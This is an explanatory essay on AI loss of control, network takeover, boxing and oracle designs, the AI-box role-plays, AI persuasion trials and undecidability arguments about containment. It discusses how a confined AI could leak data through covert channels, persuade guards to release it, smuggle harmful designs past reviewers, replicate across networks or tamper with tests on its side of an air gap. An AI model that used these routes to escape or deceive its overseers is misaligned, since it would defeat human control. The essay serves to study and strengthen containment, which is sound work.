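# Can humanity keep control of powerful AI systems and stop them from taking over information networks?

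## What would it mean to keep control, and what would it mean to lose a network?

Control of an AI system is people's ability to limit, correct and stop it, whatever its goals. This is easy with a chatbot that only answers questions. It is much harder when the system works unattended for days, holds passwords, and is better with computers than the staff who look after it. Researchers and governments worry about loss of control, a state in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. A system that causes this state is called a rogue AI, and the worry is that it could spread through computer networks and stay there. Much of the literature is about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best people at nearly every mental task, but a much weaker system could also do harm in a poorly maintained network.

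Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, records that some researchers consider even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The report names three conditions for loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Removing any one condition would prevent loss of control, so some remedies address the system's tendencies and others its opportunities.

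"Loss of control" has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that they differ on whether the loss must be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers does not imply permanence. The wider definition suits a question about networks better, because much of the dispute is over whether people could regain control of one.

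### Agents, weights and walls

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to these closed models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

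A model alone turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, often over many steps and with little supervision. Stix and colleagues distinguish the affordances an agent is given, which are its means of affecting the world, from its permissions, which are its authority to use them. If a company gives an agent an email account to answer complaints, the account is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may send apologies but not refunds limits its permissions.

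Developers who want to see what an agent does before they trust it usually put it in a sandbox, an isolated software environment in which a model can act without touching outside systems. The model may share a physical machine with other programs, separated from them by software that limits the files it can open and the connections it can make. An air gap physically separates a computer from every outside network. AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, gives the official American definition, under which data may still cross, but only by hand and under human control. In practice, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, someone copies the data to a removable drive and carries it over. Neither a sandbox nor an air gap cuts the system off from the people who read its output.

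### Control, alignment and containment

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. Containment means keeping the system inside an environment from which it can affect the outside only through permitted channels. People often confuse these with control, and the example of the agent with the company email account shows how all three differ.

Suppose the agent does exactly what the company wants, replying honestly and promising nothing it shouldn't. But the one employee who knew how to suspend it has left, and nobody else can find the setting. The agent is aligned, but the company has no control over it. Nobody notices until the company changes its complaints policy and the agent keeps replying under the old one.

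Now suppose training rewarded the agent for closing complaints, and it closes them by falsely telling customers their money is on its way. A clerk reads every message before it is sent and can revoke the agent's password at any time. The agent is misaligned, but it is under control as long as the clerk can tell false replies from true ones.

In neither case has the company contained the agent, because a live email account can reach anyone with an address. The company could instead connect the agent to a copy of the mail system that has invented customers and can't send messages outside. The agent would then be contained no matter what it wrote, but it couldn't answer real customers. The staff might still be unable to stop it from lying to the invented ones, though they would know that the lies stayed inside the copy.

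Researchers disagree about whether alignment ensures control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. People might also control an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures, they write, though researchers dispute whether any measures are sufficient for highly capable systems. But *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) argues that alignment, while necessary, does not guarantee that people can interrupt, override or redirect an agent while it runs. The paper introduces a test of this with 900 tasks, each of which pairs a job for the agent with a control condition and a restricted action that the agent should not complete.

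The two positions differ less than they seem to. Uuk and colleagues describe an ideal system, which would accept an order to stop because its developers intend it to. The other paper is about agents as companies now train them. No company can check that its agent is perfectly aligned, so a way of stopping it that works only if it cooperates is a poor safeguard.

### Degrees of network takeover

An information network consists of the computers, links, accounts and services that people use to store and move data. The email agent is already inside one, with permission. Taking over a network means gaining use of it, or authority over it, that its owners did not grant. A takeover can be limited or very extensive.

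In the mildest degree of loss, an AI system uses one machine without permission. The email agent might run a program on a colleague's laptop that nobody gave it access to. The owner can disconnect the laptop, wipe it and change the passwords. Harm may already have happened, since one laptop can hold many secrets, but the owner can recover control quickly and without help.

Gaining administrator rights across an organisation is much more serious. An administrator can create and delete accounts, install software on every machine and alter the records of who did what. An intruder with those rights has the same tools the staff would use to find and remove it, and the staff can no longer trust what their screens show. Criminals who lock up a company's files for ransom often have this level of access. Organisations usually recover by rebuilding from copies the intruder could not reach, and Bengio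 and colleagues list backups in air-gapped storage among the defences against AI-enabled attacks.

At the next degree, copies of the AI system run on the machines of many organisations. The police can stop a person who breaks into a thousand companies by arresting them, but there is no single place to stop an AI system whose weights are on a thousand sets of suitable hardware. Every owner has to act, because the system can spread again from any copy that remains. Uuk and colleagues call the ability to spread this way autonomous replication, and split it into copying the weights to an outside server and adapting to the new surroundings. An AI system that controlled many machines from one place would be a lesser problem, because switching off that place would end the activity, even if the companies still had cleaning up to do.

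At the last degree, nobody can remove the AI system without shutting down services people depend on. Engineers may know exactly which machines to turn off, but those machines may also be running hospital records, card payments or the dispatch of electricity. Whether the AI system stays then depends on how long a society can do without those services.

Stix and colleagues offer a scale for judging how bad each of these would be. They rated twelve scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event affects, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from these drew three classes. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. An AI system on one stolen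 laptop would normally count as a deviation. One embedded in the payment system would be a bounded loss of control. Taking over networks would not in itself be a strict loss of control, so showing that an AI could seize many computers does not show that it could end humanity.

An AI system could also reach the last degree without breaking in anywhere. A company or government may hand one service after another to AI systems, with proper authorisation each time, until removing them would cost more than anyone will pay. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system itself undermines oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss as more likely than an instantaneous one. Owners can also lose control of a network without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and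 colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an AI system that merely wrecks the mail server has taken control away from the company without gaining any.

### Source, target and recovery

People can try to stop an AI system at its source, the developer's environment: the servers that hold the weights, the sandbox where the developer tests the model, and the monitoring around both. One organisation owns all of this, knows what it is guarding and can cut the power. But these defences don't protect anyone from copies of the model running elsewhere. If thieves copy the weights, or the developer publishes them, every machine that can run the model becomes a new source, and most of the new owners will have no sandbox or monitoring.

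They can also try to stop it by protecting the systems it would attack. A hospital can repair the flaws in its software, require a second proof of identity at every login, and divide its network into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. These measures work the same way whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a stolen model or a criminal using a chatbot, and the hospital doesn't need to know how the attacker thinks. But millions of organisations with very unequal money and skill would have to do this work, and an attacker can choose among them.

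The remaining case is recovery after the system has spread, when someone has to notice it, isolate the affected machines and restore clean copies while keeping essential services running. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Even so, researchers have begun to give recovery more weight. Casper and Mindermann made the resilience of society a separate branch of their 2026 agenda because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

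Engineers like to have several barriers because they are less likely to all fail than one is. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox and a hardened network each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a very capable AI, the failures may not be independent, because defeating the sandbox takes much the same skill as defeating the network. Both would then fail together more often than one time in a hundred, though several barriers would still be better than one.

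### Three disputed claims

The worry about losing control of intelligent machines predates the networks. In 1951, the computer scientist Alan Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but would still feel humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge repeated Good's proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and called confining such a machine "intrinsically impractical", disagreeing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine it and safely use its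 results.

Drexler's view survives as the claim that a sealed environment can hold a very capable AI system and still let something useful out. For decades the two sides could argue only from thought experiments, until the escapes of 2026 gave them actual cases.

Another claim is that people can make AI safer through iterative correction, which means deploying a system, observing its failures, repairing them and repeating. Defenders of this claim hope in particular for warning shots, which are failures serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. Opponents point to the "first critical try", the first occasion on which an AI system could take control irreversibly if it chose to, leaving nobody able to correct the failure. The two sides disagree largely about whether the lessons of the small failures would still hold on that occasion.

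The third claim is that people can insulate networks so well that even a hostile and very capable AI system could not get in, or could not spread beyond a few machines. They would do this by hardening systems, which means changing them to make them harder to break into or misuse. People disagree about whether this is possible in principle and whether it can be done in time, because hardening protects a network only once it is in place.

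These claims depend on one another. Iterative correction works only if failures leave people in charge, so it also depends on something to keep failures small, such as a sandbox that usually holds, a network where a breach compromises one machine instead of thousands, or a recovery plan that works. With hardened networks, people could survive an escape from a sandbox and learn from it. But even a perfect sandbox could not contain a model whose weights are already public.

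## Could a very capable AI be kept in a sealed environment and still be useful?

"Boxing", the strictest form of containment, means running an AI system on isolated hardware and letting it communicate with only a few people through a single channel, usually text. A system with no channel would be safe but useless. People will act on what comes through the channel, so boxing protects them only as far as they can tell good answers from harmful ones. It therefore looks promising for some work, such as mathematics, where people can check the results, and much less promising for the inventions that people most want from a superintelligence.

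### What a sealed program can leak

The problem goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. A rented tax program, for example, needs the customer's income to calculate the tax, and the program's owner might want that information too. Operating systems could already stop a program from opening files it had no right to open, but they could not easily stop it from passing on the data it needed to do its job.

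Lampson sorted the possible leaks by channel. Storage channels are places such as files, where the program can write something that its owner reads later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The owner gets a copy, and the amount charged can encode a little data. Covert channels are side effects that nobody designed for communication, such as the load the program puts on the machine, which other programs can observe.

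Lampson thought total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, was impractical because a program can hardly run without calling the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program keep no memory from one run to the next, and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined as well. The customer would also specify the bill and the load on the machine in advance, and the operating system would enforce these, slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement took too many resources, the customer could accept a leak and limit its rate. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list every channel through which information could leak in even a moderately complex system.

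These rules protect the customer's data from the program's owner, but they do little to protect the customer from the program's answer. Lampson treated that as a separate and less troubling problem. He noted that a customer who gets a wrong answer at least has evidence of it and can claim compensation. With a very capable AI, the answer is the more serious problem, because it is the most likely way for the system to do harm and compensation may not help.

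The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI and proposed that people ask it only questions they could eventually answer without it, and accept only answers from a short list. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising cancer treatments, each of which would take three years to develop, and asks the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, and the scientist might have made either choice anyway. A good answer saves three years, and a bad one leaves the scientist no worse off than an unlucky coin toss would.

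The protocol blocks nearly all communication from the AI system, but the system still chooses the answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations. If the questions are related, people could take twenty steps, each reasonable on its own, towards a result that none of them would have approved. The protocol also gives up most of what a superintelligence could offer, since the system can only rank ideas that people have already had. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time.

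### Machines that only answer questions

Other researchers wanted to keep more of the usefulness. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle has no email account, robot arm or bank balance, but its answers may be long and may contain ideas new to their readers. The paper found that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* attributes some of the difficulty to people, who can fall into traps, be manipulated into granting access (social engineering) or simply come to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as strictly safer than AI systems with general powers to act, partly because people can add further precautions to an oracle.

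Some of these precautions repeat Lampson's. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists resetting the oracle after every question, which makes it memoryless, like Lampson's program. Here the purpose is to prevent the oracle from manipulating its users over a long series of answers.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that the box is perfect and points out that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. It offers two designs. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a fixed set of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. A counterfactual oracle is certain to have been shut down before anyone reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the reader. The second design is clever, but it is safe only if the system's aims do not extend past its own shutdown. Developers would have to get that much of alignment right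 before the box was useful, yet people usually propose boxes for systems whose aims they do not trust.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) considers the whole laboratory rather than only the AI's answers. It grades containment by the burden on the developer. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds a modest burden, for example by preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and might limit the system to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order or house it in a data centre in a very inaccessible place.

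Each stricter grade of containment restricts the AI more but is less likely to be in use when it is needed. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would slow them down. They also don't think light containment would hold a superintelligence. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more remained. They recommend layers of dissimilar barriers and tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. Turchin (2021) similarly proposed several levels of confinement, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, as an additional measure that could stop some treacherous systems.

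*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) also makes a mathematical argument against all such schemes, but the best-known objection is not mathematical.

### Alice

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Its developers hope that it will give them remarkable new technology through her. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, because if people understood them all, they would hardly need the AI. When she orders the materials, assembles the parts and switches the machine on, she acts as the AI's "arms and legs".

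Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably talk anyone into anything. Readers often take this to be their argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Alice may be alert, loyal and immune to flattery and still build a device that does something other than what she was told. Vinge made the same point in 1993, when he imagined a confined mind whose "helpful advice" would incidentally set it free. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes the passage.

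From this they conclude that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that people lose that safety as soon as they make it useful by letting it affect the world. The first claim is plainly right. The second depends on Alice being unable to check what she receives, and in many kinds of work she could check it.

### Answers that people can check

Finding the factors of a very large number may be beyond any computer, but checking them takes one multiplication, and the result is the same whoever supplied them. Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. If the AI writes its proof in a formal language, a small program can check it line by line, accepting it only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The AI cannot persuade the program to accept an invalid proof, and the check works even if no person could have found the proof.

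Proof checking leaves two gaps. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement matches what they meant. A long proof is also a long message from the AI system to whoever reads it, so a cautious laboratory could show the proof only to the checker and tell people only whether it passed. Mathematicians would then lose the chance to learn why a theorem was true, but they would still get far more than Yampolskiy's protocol allows.

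Some computer programs belong to the same group. Developers can ask for a program along with a proof that it meets a written specification, and then they need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This works well for a sorting routine but badly for "a good assistant for hospital staff", because nobody knows how to write that down precisely.

A drug is even harder to check. Regulators could put a drug designed by an AI system through the same trials as any other, and the trials would catch one that didn't work or that made patients ill within a year or two. But drug trials are designed to catch honest mistakes, and a hostile designer who knew the length of the trial could choose a harm that appeared after it ended. A network design is harder still, because engineers can confirm that data flows as it should and still miss a weakness that appears only under conditions they never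 thought to test. The hospital in the previous section might install such a design to keep intruders out.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a way to study advice that people can only partly check. A chess player receives advice from an oracle that may want the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds, which are bad enough that ignoring the oracle is better than always obeying it. The oracle is therefore useful only if the player can sometimes recognise good advice. Players can do this to a degree by looking a few moves ahead, although the harm in a bad move may take twenty moves to show. The paper asks how the oracle's usefulness changes as the gap in skill widens, or when the player may ask questions. It predicts that the oracle approach will work for a short period at best. That seems a fair guess wherever the check depends on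 the player's own judgement, but a wider gap in skill doesn't make a multiplication harder to check.

So Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the trade-off for proofs, factoring problems and well-specified programs, but describe it accurately for most engineering and medicine. The value of a boxed superintelligence would depend on how many important problems people can restate in one of those first three forms.

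### The AI-box role-plays

Even where Alice can check the answers, she might be talked into opening the box. Because people often told him that no words could have this effect, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself in what he called the AI-box experiment. Under the rules on his 2002 web page, two people meet in a private text chat for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the "gatekeeper", who alone can let it out. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to listen to reason, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must decide to let the AI out, so typing the words of release by mistake does not count. Afterwards, neither may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

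Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let him out. The only rules agreed for these games covered secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, but says he had kept to the AI's side of them anyway. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games for larger sums, played after people began offering stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, for a total of three wins in five, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports 26 more games by Justin Corwin, who had no time limit, approached his gatekeepers himself, and also won many of his games but not all.

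We can learn little from these games. Three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky played the early games against people who said they could not imagine being persuaded, and the later ones against people who, he thought, were mostly curious. Every gatekeeper knew that no AI would actually get out. Since the conversations are secret, nobody can rule out that a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would not apply to a real guard, such as wanting to help make a point about the danger of AI. Yudkowsky's accounts of the bets are also inconsistent. According to the 2002 page, he would have paid if he failed, but according to a footnote to the Alice essay, he staked nothing and the gatekeeper paid when he won.

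The two defeats are not reassuring either. A person played the AI for a few hours, and a person's failure to persuade someone is little evidence that a superintelligence would fail. The rules also excluded methods that a real system could use. For instance, if the gatekeeper accepted a complicated blueprint from the AI, that did not count as an escape, so the games never tested the Alice argument. The games do show that being unable to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists, though Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

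### What trials of AI persuasion have measured

Far better evidence now exists on how persuasive AI systems are, although the people they persuaded were members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who included four world champions and were paid to prepare, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

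The AI models in these experiments had been writing about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting how much and how fast a boxed AI can write therefore makes it less persuasive, as the designers of low-bandwidth oracles would expect. But the limited AI still matched some of the best human persuaders, and these models were far short of superintelligence.

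The way staff communicate with a sealed AI can also affect how much it persuades them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by one, depending on the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. This supports having staff read written reports instead of chatting with the AI, and perhaps giving them time away from it before important decisions.

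Persuasion also requires a chance to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert version was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage economic topics, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. An AI system that could discuss only protein chemistry with its guards would have few natural occasions to raise its own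 release. But guards have to read whatever the system writes, so in that respect their situation is closer to the open conversation.

No one in these trials was asked to break a rule. People can change their minds about a policy without consequence, while a guard who lets the AI out betrays an employer, may lose a career, and has been trained for exactly this situation. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale therefore doesn't mean a 13% chance of escape. Measures of opinion may not even predict what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

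Trials that measured actions show effects too large to dismiss. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people each chose one of five books, one of which was sponsored. Between 22.4% and 61.2% chose the sponsored book, depending on how the system presented it, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But participants in these trials had no reason to resist. A trial with trained guards, a real rule and a real penalty for breaking it would be much more informative, and it would not be hard to run with today's models.

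### Guards, rules and shifts

Defenders of containment think the role-plays gave the AI side too many advantages. The gatekeeper is alone, untrained, obliged to keep talking and able to open the box. A real laboratory can screen out applicants who seem easy to manipulate, train the rest, and rotate them so that nobody spends long with the system. It can also forbid certain topics and require answers in a dry format. Most importantly, it can ensure that the people who talk to the AI have no means of releasing it. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is easier than ordinary company security in one respect, because very few people need to deal with the system directly.

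Separating the people who read the system's output from those who can release it seems to be the best of these measures. The system would have to persuade a reader to persuade someone else, who could refuse, and requiring several people to approve a release would make it harder still. The scheme would have to cover everyone with physical access to the laboratory, though. Yudkowsky's page mentions a night janitor with a mobile phone, and Babcock and colleagues warn that people without training may not realise that plugging something in can matter.

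Rotating the guards is less clearly helpful. It shortens each guard's exposure but exposes more guards, and one failure is enough to break containment. If each shift carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one over a thousand shifts is about 63%, however the laboratory divides the shifts among its staff. Rotation helps only if it makes each shift safer, for instance because manipulation takes weeks to work. Guards who move on quickly are also less likely to notice changes in the system's behaviour.

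In principle, the laboratory can also control what the system knows. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers choose all the information a contained AI learns from, so they could keep it from books on psychology, negotiation and computer security, and from facts about the staff. Developers have largely given up this control by training their models on enormous collections of text from the internet, which cover all of those subjects. Withholding such knowledge was always going to be difficult, because a system meant to learn what people value has to learn a great deal about people, and the same knowledge helps in manipulating them.

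None of these measures addresses the Alice argument, because rules for guards only protect against persuasion. A screened, rested and incorruptible guard who cannot open the box can still pass on a design that nobody can check, since the laboratory built the channel for passing on designs. The only protection against a harmful design is to check it or decline to build it.

Defenders also say that even imperfect containment is worth having, since it gives developers time, while a partly aligned superintelligence could be a catastrophe. That is persuasive if the developers use the time. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing systems while researchers develop more lasting kinds of safety. Containment suits testing better than invention, because people can study how a system behaves without building anything it designs. But the system might behave well only until it is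 out. Babcock and colleagues note that an air gap does not help with this, because it does not stop a system from tampering with the tests and monitors on its own side of the gap.

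## Does mathematics show that containment is impossible?

Screening guards and adding barriers can make it less likely that an AI system escapes a laboratory, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that these measures can never make containment total, because that would require a calculation no computer can carry out. Their theorem is correct, but it covers less than their title, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained," suggests. They call a superintelligence containable if some procedure stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act at all other times. A box that keeps a system away from the outside world does not have to let it act whenever it would be harmless.

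### From halting to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number never does. It can be hard to tell whether a longer program will stop. Running it may not help, since a program that is still going after a week might finish tomorrow. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in a finite time, whether the program will stop.

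Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a procedure, called the checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on a copy of itself, enters an endless loop if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

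Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm. Suppose a procedure called Harm could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world, and then carries out a routine that certainly harms someone. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody. So:

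Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true exactly when T stops on I.

Anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem by applying Harm to HaltHarm, without running HaltHarm. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, Harm cannot exist. The containment procedure has to use Harm to check a program before letting it run, so that procedure cannot exist either. To apply this result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available to it.

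The argument hardly depends on how harm is defined. If the last routine printed a comma instead of causing harm, the same steps would show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will print a comma. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that this holds for any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

### What a cautious filter can do

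The theorem rules out a procedure that always gives an answer, never approves a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. A procedure that sometimes refuses harmless programs can still avoid approving any harmful ones, as one that refused every program would. The theorem also does not prevent people from judging many individual cases correctly. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes this point about the halting problem. The practical value of a safe filter depends on how many useful programs it has to refuse.

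Suppose the only harmful thing a program can do is open a certain valve. A filter runs each program on its input inside a simulated computer, for at most a fixed number of steps, and approves the program only if it finishes within that limit without trying to open the valve. The step counts below are invented for illustration.

| Program | Steps needed | Harmful? | Limit of 1,000 steps | Limit of 1,000,000 steps |
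|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up 200 invoices | 600 | No | Approved | Approved |
| Sort 10,000 patient records | 130,000 | No | Refused | Approved |
| Forecast tomorrow's weather | 10 billion | No | Refused | Refused |
| Count forever, then open the valve | Endless | No | Refused | Refused |
| Count to 5,000, then open the valve | About 5,000 | Yes | Refused | Refused |

The filter never approves the harmful program, and it avoids having to solve the halting problem by rejecting any program that doesn't finish within the step limit. But it rejects two of the three useful programs at the lower limit, and still rejects the weather forecast at the higher one. Whatever the limit, some useful program will need more steps. Raising the limit also makes checking slower, because the filter has to run each program before the user can. Each approval also covers only the input that the filter tried.

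Filters that read a program's code can cover every input at once. The operating system Linux uses one in a system called eBPF, which lets users add small programs to its core, to decide which programs to allow. According to slides from the Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab, the filter must prove that a program terminates, performs no illegal operation and uses memory safely. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026) explains that a version in the networking toolkit DPDK forbids unbounded loops and requires a program to return within a limited number of instructions.

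These filters also reject some safe programs. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, attributes this partly to the Linux filter tracking the range of each number but not the relations between numbers. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10 and y is 10 − x, their sum is always 10. A filter that tracks only the two ranges must allow for a sum of up to 20, so it rejects a program that uses the sum to look up an entry in an 11-entry table. Sun proposes that when the filter can't establish that a program is safe, a separate program should do the harder reasoning and return a proof for the filter to check. The filter could then approve more programs without becoming less strict.

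Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can use approximate solutions, but write that even in the best case these would misjudge whether a machine is harmful a small share of the time. Their theorem doesn't determine whether those errors would be approving harmful programs or refusing harmless ones, and a cautious filter can make only the second kind.

### Do the impossibility arguments reach real systems?

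After the paper drew wide press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one harmless sentence and then stops is safe.

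The assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program was meant to answer this objection. CSER responds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. This response is less convincing now that developers routinely let agents write and run their own code. But the ability to run any program does not by itself make a system dangerous. In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues let T be any program and treat it as harmless because it is isolated from the outside world. Developers can likewise limit what a system does with its results without predicting what it will compute.

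They can also limit how long it runs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that an ordinary neural network always stops because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each output. An agent that calls the network in a loop might run forever, but ending the loop after a set number of rounds prevents this. They also propose checking every output and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy answer. This makes the system less useful, and they concede that the main difficulty is defining what counts as acceptable.

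Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finite systems are not so easy to check. In principle, someone could examine every state of a finite computer, but 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. And no single procedure can settle the question for all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be always right, complete (able to recognise every safe system) and fast. This doesn't rule out a cautious filter, which gives up completeness.

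Gumbau Mezquita's results on self-modifying systems are more relevant to practice. If a system can rewrite its own code, no general procedure can determine in advance whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is. Developers can still refuse any change that comes without a proof of safety, or pause the system after each change until they have checked the new version, but both would slow them down. The paper also shows that a system can pass any finite set of tests and still misbehave on a case outside it. This is a sound warning about testing, but it does not apply to a proof that covers all inputs, such as the proof that doubling any whole number gives an even number.

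Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the argument about harm with four others. She argues that "complete control" is impossible, meaning that nobody can fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it follows safety requirements in every possible scenario. One argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any sufficiently powerful formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Haider compares these statements with the order "Disobey this order", which no machine can obey. But nobody needs to give that order, and an operator who gave it could still cut the power.

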